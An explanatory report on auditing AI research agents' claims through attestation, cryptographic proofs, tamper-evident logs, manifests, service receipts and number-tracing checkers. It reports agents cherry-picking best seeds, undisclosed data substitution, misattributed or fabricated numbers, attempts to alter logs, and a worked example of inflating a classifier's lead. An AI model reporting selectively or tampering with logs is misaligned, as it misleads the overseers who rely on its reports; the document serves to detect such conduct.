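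The slowdown is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and close to zero for one with 70 billion. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting an Intel processor with an Nvidia H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds on average over 100 attestations.

Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes a trend towards designs that gain speed by giving up resistance to physical attacks, which matters if the company making the claim also owns the machine. Readers also need an up-to-date list of the hashes of acceptable programs, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, because even a perfect attestation is of little use if the program has a known bug.

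Agents write new code during a run, so an attestation made at launch covers the harness but not a script that the agent writes an hour later. To cover such scripts, the harness would have to hash each one and its input data before running it, and include those hashes in the attested output. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the model needs its own attestation.

### What proofs of computation add

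A cryptographic proof of computation can show that a particular program produced a particular output from particular inputs, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. A proof that also hides chosen inputs, such as a model's parameters, is a zero-knowledge proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps.

The prover first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's parameters. It then expresses the computation as a large set of equations. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a very large sum without calculating it. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the prover's answer halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover that cheats will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward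 to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Producing these proofs is much slower than running the model. The following figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg's *Sable* (2026) give only a rough idea of the overhead, because the systems differ in hardware and level of security.

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) | 803 seconds |
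| Sable | A 32-billion-parameter model processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents |
| FlashProve | A 401-billion-parameter model chose the next token after a 1,024-token text | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning (further training) on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |

Producing text with a proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it without one. For fine-tuning, the factor is about a thousand. Proving one answer is therefore practical, but proving a long training run step by step usually takes too long.

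Sable's proofs are also large, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. They are not zero-knowledge, and a secret model's parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the parameters and has proofs of about 19 MB. But by default each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that models often use to generate text.

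A proof also requires exact arithmetic, but models normally use rounded numbers, and their results can vary slightly between machines. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For the model in the table, the two versions had the same top-ranked next token at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the converted model, so a company would have to use that version for its actual answers.

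Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts a model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals a sampled path through the network. Committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A given check may miss a small change outside the sampled path.

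For an agent's report, the main limit of a proof is that it covers only a particular computation. A proof about the agent's language model can show that the model wrote "All tests pass" after receiving a particular text. It doesn't show that the tests ran or passed, because it doesn't verify any tool outputs in that text.

Proving the evaluation of a trained model would be more useful. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. For 512-token inputs, proving the operations it covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the parameters took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. A similar proof for classifier B could confirm its accuracy on a test set without revealing the model,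 but a reader still wouldn't know how the agent trained B or how many other versions it tried.

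## How can a reader tell whether anything was left out?

An agent can mislead readers without reporting any false numbers if it runs an experiment many times and reports only the best results. Suppose classifier B's accuracy across seeds is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the agent runs 20 seeds and reports the best five, their mean will be about 1.2 points above B's true average, which is more than half of B's reported 2.1-point lead over A. The hashes would still match, because all five results files would be genuine.

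### Choosing the best result

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. They score candidate experiments and continue with the one they rate highest.

Researchers normally choose between candidates using training data and a separate validation set, and use the test data only once, at the end. If a system picks whichever candidate did best on the test data, its reported score is partly luck.

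The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that the models could not have seen it before. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so the best candidate in training now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way with the original and reversed scores. Each system made 200 choices in each condition.

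| System | Candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. The experiment measured choices among five prepared candidates, so it doesn't show how often finished papers hide failed runs. Both systems also used models that are now well out of date.

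Another test revealed undisclosed changes to the data. Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had often used only part of the supplied data or created its own, and some of its papers didn't mention this. The researchers found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering metrics.

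According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a conference that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly and reported only the best of several runs. The preprint supports the narrower claim that the systems favour good test scores and sometimes substitute data without disclosing it.

### What an auditor can find with the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect four problems: selective reporting, leakage of test data into training, unsuitable benchmarks and misused metrics. For each problem, they collected 200 projects, half of which had that problem. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so they inserted them by hand. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

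| Measure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four problems | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Problems detected, all four | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged, all four | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Selective reporting detected | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Projects without selective reporting flagged for it | 25.0% | 27.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it detected selective reporting more than twice as often, but still missed a third of the cases. A newer model might do better, but no model could detect a discarded run from a paper that never mentions it.

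Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes similar evidence from a study of 936 research agents. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers reading the text had missed. Some groups of these agents commonly acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, so selective reporting is not inevitable.

### Rerunning the agent to detect selection

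Current models are still highly selective about which results they report if the prompt encourages it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. An analysis chosen in advance would produce a significant result (a p-value of 0.05 or less) about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

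Some agents tried to correct for having tested several hypotheses. This didn't solve the problem, because the agents had also used the data to decide which hypotheses to include in the correction.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a complete log. An agent is a program, so a researcher can reset it and rerun it with the same prompt on many random subsamples of the data. For each subsample, the researcher records whether the agent picks its original analysis, and also runs that analysis to see how favourable the result is.

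The selection multiplier, λ, compares two rates: how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks at least as favourable as it originally did, and how often it picks the analysis overall. If results don't affect the choice, λ is 1. If the agent is twice as likely to pick the analysis when it looks good, λ is 2. By Bayes' theorem, the p-value after allowing for selection is essentially:

`corrected p = λ × p`

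With λ = 2, a reported p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.08, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

The method also tests agents' claims about their own restraint. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

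The correction requires many extra runs, stable behaviour and an accurate description of the chosen analysis. It also covers only the agent's choices. If a person tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best result, rerunning the agent with that prompt won't reveal the other nine.

### Why a signed log can't show that every action is in it

An audit of the logs works only if the discarded runs are there. Zhao and colleagues prove that signing the log doesn't provide this assurance. Once the parties have agreed on the policy, scope, records and decision rule, an audit of a claim about every action ends in one of three verdicts:

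- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records establish that they include every action covered by the claim, and that each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

The proof compares two possible histories that could leave the same records. For example, the claim might be that the agent's report includes every run of classifier B. In one history, the agent ran five seeds and logged all five. In the other, it ran 20 and logged only the best five. The two logs can be identical, including their hashes and signatures.

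An auditor who sees only the log has to give the same verdict whether there were five runs or 20. "Supported" would be wrong if there were 20, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were five, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that avoids error in both cases.

The same reasoning applies whenever the audited party could have left out a violation without changing anyone else's records. Depositing the log's hash with an outsider doesn't help, because the hash covers only the entries the party chose to write.

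The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent record keepers are accurate. If the party could also invent entries, its log would be even less useful as support, and contradictions would be harder to establish because an auditor could no longer assume that every logged action took place.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log that detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry in the paper's own tests. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

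### The email case, step by step

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with the invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. Under the firm's policy, every external email with an attachment needs a permission issued by the authorization server. The permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The claim is that every such email in March complied.

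Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's configuration, which allows emails to any address and includes an approval step. The auditor can't yet tell whether the claim is true, because the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent.

The auditor then obtains the three logs and checks one email. The authorization server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and attachment hash match in all three logs. This email complied, but the claim covers every other email as well.

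Another email went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the chat interface. The authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no permission for the email. The missing permission contradicts the claim about March, whatever the remaining records show. The user may well have meant to send the email, but the policy still required a permission.

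The surviving records can't establish what happened with two of the emails described earlier, one because the server log was lost and the other because it is missing from the agent's log. A gateway record of which program had connected could have shown whether the agent sent the second email.

One email and a complete log of permissions were enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor would have had to match every March delivery to a permission and show that no email could bypass the gateway. Zhao and colleagues constructed these records for teaching and haven't tested the method on a real agent.

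### Comparing the log with a second record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a log protected by a hash chain with one kept independently. They added a hash chain to the log that aider, a coding harness, keeps of its own runs, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash check, because aider had computed the hashes from the false entries. The log kept outside aider exposed the false records in all 28 runs.

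The outside log covers two points that the harness can't avoid. One program sits between the harness and the model and records every request and reply, and another records which processes start and which files change. A comparison program then checks the outside log against the harness's own log. An entry only in the outside log suggests that the harness omitted something, and an entry only in the harness's log suggests a fabrication.

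In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs, then copied 66 of the logs and altered one entry in each copy. The program caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

Readers without the outside log did much worse. In a separate set of 115 altered logs and their originals, a Claude Sonnet 5 reader correctly flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, correctly flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

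Logs can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In Dai and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 cases. During tests, agents have also tried to alter logs they could access.

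Recording both the model's messages and the processes matters if the harness also deceives the model. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also appeared in the outside record of the model's messages. The record of processes still contained the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

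The researchers inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. Their tests used tasks that took at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works on runs that last for days.

### Fixing the list of runs in advance

An outside log shows only what passed through it, so the reader also needs a manifest to tell whether a planned run is missing. A manifest is a list, fixed in advance, of the runs, settings and files that the experiment should include. For the classifiers, it would list ten runs: A and B, each with seeds 1 to 5. A reader who receives nine results then knows that one is missing, even if all nine are genuine.

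The manifest has to come from the research plan, not from the program that launches the experiments. Otherwise it can repeat that program's omissions, as happened with the agent that reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, combine a manifest with a signed receipt for each run. They ask whether the evidence is enough to recompute a claim, which they call sufficiency, and whether the records include every planned run, which they call coverage. Their condition for sufficiency is:

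`for all τ1, τ2: φ_E(τ1) = φ_E(τ2) ⇒ c(τ1) = c(τ2)`

Here τ1 and τ2 are two possible runs, φ_E is the evidence kept from a run, and c is the true value of the claim. If two runs leave the same evidence, the claim must have the same value in both, or the evidence can't determine that value. This is the same idea as the two histories in Zhao and colleagues' proof, applied to the contents of a single record.

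Zhu and Chang study simulated hotel sales, where one claim concerns the buyer's surplus. This is the offer's value to the buyer minus both the price and the value of the buyer's best alternative. Suppose two buyers each pay 100 and have an alternative worth 10, but one values the room at 130 and the other at 150. Their surpluses are 20 and 40. A record of only the price is the same for both, so it isn't sufficient to verify a claim about surplus.

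A complete transcript can fail in the same way if the buyer's valuation was never part of the conversation. A transcript with the final outcome determined none of the 12 kinds of claim that ClaimReceipt covers. ClaimReceipt's own evidence determined all 12, as expected, because the researchers designed the format around those claims.

The manifest, signed with one key before the runs start, lists every planned transaction, the conditions to compare, the software versions, the retry rules, and the analysis method and thresholds. A ticket for each planned transaction is then signed with another key. Every transaction must end with a signed receipt, even if the buyer rejects the offer. The verifier compares the receipts with the manifest and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each check.

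An agent that may repeat failed runs could also repeat a run with a disappointing result by calling it a failure. To prevent this, ClaimReceipt keeps every attempt. Its verifier rejected a constructed case in which a retry concealed an earlier attempt, but accepted a legitimate retry that left both attempts visible.

### Results on past and new runs

Zhu and Chang first applied the verifier to 1,392 records from earlier experiments. Its five verdicts matched those of a previous manual audit, and it recomputed every recorded economic result. For 600 scripted transactions, it could replay the whole process. For the other 792, most of which involved a language model, it started from the recorded offer, because a model may produce a different output if run again.

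One of these experiments compared sellers with and without a guardrail, a restriction on their behaviour. The verifier marked the comparison invalid because the two groups also used different formats for their offers. In a later version with matching formats and repeated runs, the guardrail's estimated effect was +37.6, with a 95% confidence interval from -34.2 to 109.3, and the verifier returned "inconclusive".

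The verifier also gave the expected verdict on 11 faults the researchers introduced, and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes. But the researchers reconstructed the manifests for all the past experiments afterwards, so these results can't rule out that a run was missing from the 1,392.

A coverage test used 30 new transactions, with 15 buyer profiles under two conditions. The manifest was signed and outside timestamps were obtained before the first ticket was issued. All 30 transactions produced receipts, 24 for accepted offers and six for rejected ones, and the coverage check passed.

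The researchers then withheld the last receipt. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, so checking hashes and signatures alone would not have revealed the omission. The verifier marked coverage inconclusive because the manifest listed 30 transactions. It also did not support summaries of the results, since the missing transaction could have changed them. The check that both groups had used the same procedure still passed.

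Withholding the buyers' private valuations had the opposite effect. The coverage check passed because all 30 receipts were present, but the economic claims became inconclusive. A bundle of evidence can therefore list every run and still lack the data a reader needs to recompute a result.

Creating the receipts added 0.021% to the model's running time, and the evidence took up 9.9 KB per transaction. The written rules may be a bigger obstacle than this overhead. In an exploratory check, a language model that had read the specification correctly predicted the verifier's verdict in only three of 11 cases, so two outsiders could disagree about whether the same evidence passes.

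### Extra runs and convenient conclusions

Agents often do more than they planned. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex test, 20 times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 analyses on average, but it ran about 53. Codex planned 19 on average and ran 18, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58.

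An agent can run extra analyses without reporting selectively. A sample of human research teams also ran more analyses than they had planned, 1.8 times as many on average, often to check whether their results held under other assumptions. The report should still identify which analyses were in the manifest and which came later, because the agent may have chosen the later ones after seeing results.

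An agent can list every analysis and still choose a convenient conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of reports in which it declared support rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than loosening it.

A manifest should therefore include that rule. For the classifiers, the rule could be that the agent may call B more accurate only if B's mean accuracy over the five listed seeds is at least one point higher.

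### Receipts from the service that receives a request

A manifest covers planned work, but an agent may also take actions that nobody listed. Another party often sees these actions. If an agent books a flight, the airline's server receives the request and can record it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which services like the airline's sign receipts for the agent's owner.

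The agent sends its request with an authorization token, a signed credential that contains the owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's key, and submits it to a public log.

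The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents. The agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key. It also can't change the recipient without invalidating the token, because the token's signature covers the owner's encryption key.

A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not counting the delay in reaching the log. A company that rents out processors could do the same for classifier B by signing a receipt for every training job. The owner would then find 20 jobs where the agent had reported five, though the receipts might not show which classifier each job trained.

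The owner still can't assume that a search returns every receipt. A log might hold 20 receipts and return only ten, and all ten would pass the cryptographic checks. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs.

The biggest practical obstacle is adoption, because services have little reason to do this work for other people's agents. None were doing it when Figuera published the proposal in May 2026.

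### What remains out of reach

None of these methods reveals runs that took place before the commitment and left no outside record. An agent could try 20 seeds in private, sign a manifest that lists the best five and then rerun those five. The reruns would match the manifest. ClaimReceipt warns with every passing result that the result applies only to transactions that entered the system after the commitment.

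The agent can't choose lucky seeds if the reader supplies them, as described earlier, after the agent has committed to its code. But the agent may still have tried 50 versions of B on the same test set and kept the one that happened to suit that set. Testing the final version on new data would remove that advantage, even if nobody learns about the other 49.

Actions that no second system records also remain hidden. If an agent trains a model on a computer it controls, no outside service is involved, so there is no receipt. The owner can't tell from a log without receipts whether the agent did nothing or worked elsewhere. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the recording program, but their outside log could still miss a change to a run's final tool output, because that output never went back to the model.

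Finally, several records are little better than one if their keepers collude to deceive the reader. In the ClaimReceipt tests, the manifest and the receipts were signed with different keys, but one operator held them all. Sello assumes that at least one of the services involved is honest. Dai and colleagues compared their outside log with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. This is only a partial safeguard, because the provider could confirm what passed between the harness and the model, but not what the agent did on the machine. A reader should therefore ask which organisation controls each of the other records.

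## How does a reader audit a reported number against the recorded method?

Even if the records are intact and complete, somebody still has to compare the reported number with the runs that the method called for. An auditor who begins by searching the files for the number will often find it somewhere and may stop there. It is safer to work out first what the number should describe:

1. Write down the exact claim, including any figures it only implies.
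2. Find the recorded method and check that it predates the results.
3. List the runs that the method calls for.
4. Open the files that the report cites and recompute their hashes.
5. Find the run, metric and data split that produced the reported value.
6. Recompute any average or difference.
7. Compare the outcome with the sentence in the report.
8. Give a verdict on each claim and name anything that is missing.

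*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order to audit four agents that each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The auditor is a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, with a rubric that the researchers fixed before grading began. The auditor starts from a target set in advance, looks for proof that the code ran, and cites the file and line containing the measured value. It then tries to refute the value, for example by checking whether the agent used training data instead of test data. If the logs don't settle a question, the auditor writes its own script and recomputes the metric from the saved outputs.

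The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, and the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed, reporting 43 successes when the auditor counted only 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor counted 27.

### Auditing classifier B

In the invented example, the agent reported "B reaches 91.4%, mean of five seeds, 2.1 points above A". The recorded method told it to use seeds 1 to 5 and report mean test accuracy. Suppose that the agent's log contains eight runs of B. (The accuracies below replace those used earlier to illustrate hash chains.)

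"Mean of five seeds" could describe any five seeds, but someone who knows the method will take it to mean seeds 1 to 5. The auditor should write this reading down before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a reading afterwards that makes the number fit. The sentence then contains three claims to check: B's mean over seeds 1 to 5 is 91.4%, A's is 89.3%, and the difference is 2.1 points.

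Next, the auditor checks the dates. A timestamping service stamped the method's hash on 1 December, and the company's job scheduler, which the agent can't alter, logged the first training run on 2 December. The auditor needs both records because the stamp doesn't date the runs.

In practice, auditors may not have the records they need. In the test of research agents by Lee and colleagues, 128 of 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files and records, which included training logs for each seed and a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs. Without the plan, an auditor can still check a number against the logs but can't tell whether the agent chose the seeds after seeing their scores.

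The method specifies ten runs, with A and B each run on seeds 1 to 5. The auditor takes this list from the method, then looks for the runs in the log. The log contains all ten, plus runs of B with seeds 6, 7 and 8 that aren't in the report.

Every file's hash matches the one published when the runs finished, so the auditor can rule out later edits. The RECLAIM auditor could not rule out edits, because the agents could rewrite the command log and transcript in their evidence folders and the harness could not detect this. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore told the auditor to treat the contents of those folders as unverified claims.

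A search for "91.4" in the results files finds one match, B's accuracy with seed 8. This is the score of a single run, and the method doesn't include seed 8, but the match looks convincing because the classifier, metric and test set are all correct. The auditor then searches the transcript and finds the command that produced the reported figure. It sorts B's eight scores and averages the five highest.

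| Seed | B's test accuracy | Required by the method | Included in the reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 91.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 89.2% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 91.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 91.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 88.7% | No | No |
| 7 | 91.5% | No | Yes |
| 8 | 91.4% | No | Yes |

The auditor recomputes both means:

`reported: (91.0 + 91.8 + 91.3 + 91.5 + 91.4) / 5 = 91.4`

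`required: (88.9 + 91.0 + 89.2 + 91.8 + 91.3) / 5 = 90.44`

Of the 56 possible sets of five runs from the eight, only the best five average 91.4%, so the auditor might have guessed the explanation from the scores alone. The command is better evidence, because the agent could also have copied seed 8's score and called it a mean.

B leads A by 1.1 points (90.4 versus 89.3). The agent nearly doubled that lead by comparing B's best five of eight runs with A's five prescribed runs.

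| Claim | Verdict | Value from the records |
|---|---|---|
| B's mean over seeds 1 to 5 is 91.4% | Contradicted | 90.4% |
| A's mean over seeds 1 to 5 is 89.3% | Supported | 89.3% |
| B is 2.1 points above A | Contradicted | 1.1 points |

The auditor should allow only rounding differences here, because an audit of existing logs involves no new training. The RECLAIM rubric lets a measured value differ from the published one by 5% if the paper sets no other standard, which makes sense when an agent has retrained a model and chance affects the outcome. A 5% margin around 91.4% would run from 86.8% to 96.0% and include A's mean as well as all eight of B's scores. The rubric also forbids using the margin for claims that one method beats another.

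B still led A by 1.1 points on the prescribed seeds. If the method had included the one-point rule suggested earlier, that would have been just enough for the agent to call B more accurate. But B's own scores on those seeds differ by up to 2.9 points, so this lead is weak evidence that B would also do better with other seeds.

A corrected report would read "B reaches 90.4%, mean of seeds 1 to 5, 1.1 points above A", and would list the three extra runs. The auditor should also note what remains unchecked, such as whether the agent trained B elsewhere without the scheduler, and whether the training code does what the method describes. Other auditors could adopt a rule from the RECLAIM rubric, which requires an auditor whose confidence in a verdict is below 0.6 to name the file a person should open and what to examine there.

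### Real numbers from the wrong place

Errors like the one a text search would make here are common in agents' papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions to Lee and colleagues' test. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding passage and the three closest matches in the agent's results files, and they could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
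|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample contained a larger share of easily traceable numbers than the papers do, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 81%. The annotators couldn't find the other six numbers. Some of these came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so even these six may not be made up.

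In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as its method's error. In another, it reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the new method's score (the baseline is the existing method used for comparison). Elsewhere, an agent presented the result from one seed as the mean of three seeds. The only match for a reported overhead of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

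The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. However, both annotators belong to the research team, and all the papers come from one benchmark.

The original judge's verdicts fit this pattern, since mismatches between paper and code were common and hard-coded values were rare. In typical failures, the agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when it had run nine.

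A misattributed number is a real value from the agent's files, so searching the files for it doesn't expose the error. A simple search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the two samples and 95% in the other. An agent's files can contain thousands of values, so almost any number matches something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

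*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, similarly points out that evidence of any kind can be available and relevant without supporting the specific claim.

### Testing numbers against decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tries to trace the numbers in a paper to their source. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict each time. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, skipping plain whole numbers because most are counts or years, and looks for matching values in results files written by programs. It doesn't count matches in the agent's notes or code, since a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

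For each match, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the value in the file:

`score = shared words / (√(all distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's passage))`

In one paper, the agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, above the checker's minimum of 0.12. In another case, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 values, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker rejected it.

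A wrong number can also get a high score if the file contains many similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore makes up to ten decoys by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. It scores each decoy in the same way and calculates:

`p = (1 + decoys that score at least as well) / (1 + all decoys)`

The checker certifies the number only if p is 0.1 or less. With ten decoys, the reported number has to beat all of them, which gives a p of 1/11, or about 0.09.

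For classifier B, the decoys for 91.4% include 91.0% and 91.8%, the results for seeds 2 and 4. If the labels in the results files differ only in the seed number, both decoys score as well as the reported value. Then p is at least 3/11 (about 0.27), so the checker doesn't certify the number, though a plain search would have accepted it.

The annotators labelled 211 numbers, not counting the 45 items that weren't claims. The checker certified 85 of these, and 78 (92%) were traceable. On papers chosen after the researchers had fixed the rules, it was right about 27 of 29. This accuracy comes with low coverage. After correction for how the researchers chose the sample, the checker certifies only about 23% of the numerical claims in a paper.

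Comparing words does the most to catch misattribution. Adding this check raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise it further, but they reduced the acceptance of deliberately altered numbers from 18.9% to 1.3%. They would therefore be most useful if an agent invented a number that happened to match an unrelated value.

A certified number can still come from a bad experiment. If the agent tested B on B's own training data and labelled the result "test accuracy", the checker could certify it.

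### The checker and a language model compared

A language model can recognise matches that the checker's fixed rules miss. For each number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three closest matches, but no access to the other files. The table gives both methods' results on the 211 numbers.

| Result | Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 |
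|---|---|---|
| Traceable numbers accepted | 49% | 95% |
| Unsupported numbers accepted | 7 of 53 (13%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |

The model wrongly accepted 19 numbers, all of them real but from the wrong source, so it was weakest on the most common kind of error. It also depended on the checker's search to find candidate matches.

The two methods work better together. On the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of these were traceable. When the model accepted a number that the checker had left uncertified, it was right 80% of the time, so the model's acceptance alone isn't enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

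### Why "not certified" doesn't mean "false"

Most of the numbers that the checker doesn't certify are traceable. At the rates found for the new papers, a paper with 100 numerical claims would have 23 certified numbers and 77 uncertified ones. About 44 of those 77 would be traceable and 33 would not, so a reader who rejected all 77 would throw out more supported numbers than unsupported ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right value but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words weakened the match. In six, neighbouring values had equally good labels. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague label. These problems come from labelling and wording, and would occur even if the agent had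 reported everything correctly.

Suppose the agent had reported the correct mean for Classifier B, 90.4%, but saved only the scores of individual runs. The checker doesn't calculate averages, so it would find no matching value and label the number "untraced". It would label the misleading 91.4% "unattributed", meaning that the value exists but its source is unclear. The correct number would therefore look worse than the misleading one until somebody recomputed the mean.

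Salunkhe and colleagues use the opposite default. Their auditor has to give a low score if evidence is missing, and a correct value that it can't trace to a run gets zero. This is reasonable for a test in which the agent has to show that it did the work, but such a score doesn't mean that the number is false.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numerical claims. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. In the hand-labelled sample, the checker was about equally good at recognising traceable numbers from GPT-5.6 Sol and from the other agents, so the gap probably reflects real differences in how well the agents' numbers can be traced. The low percentages don't show that the remaining numbers are wrong.

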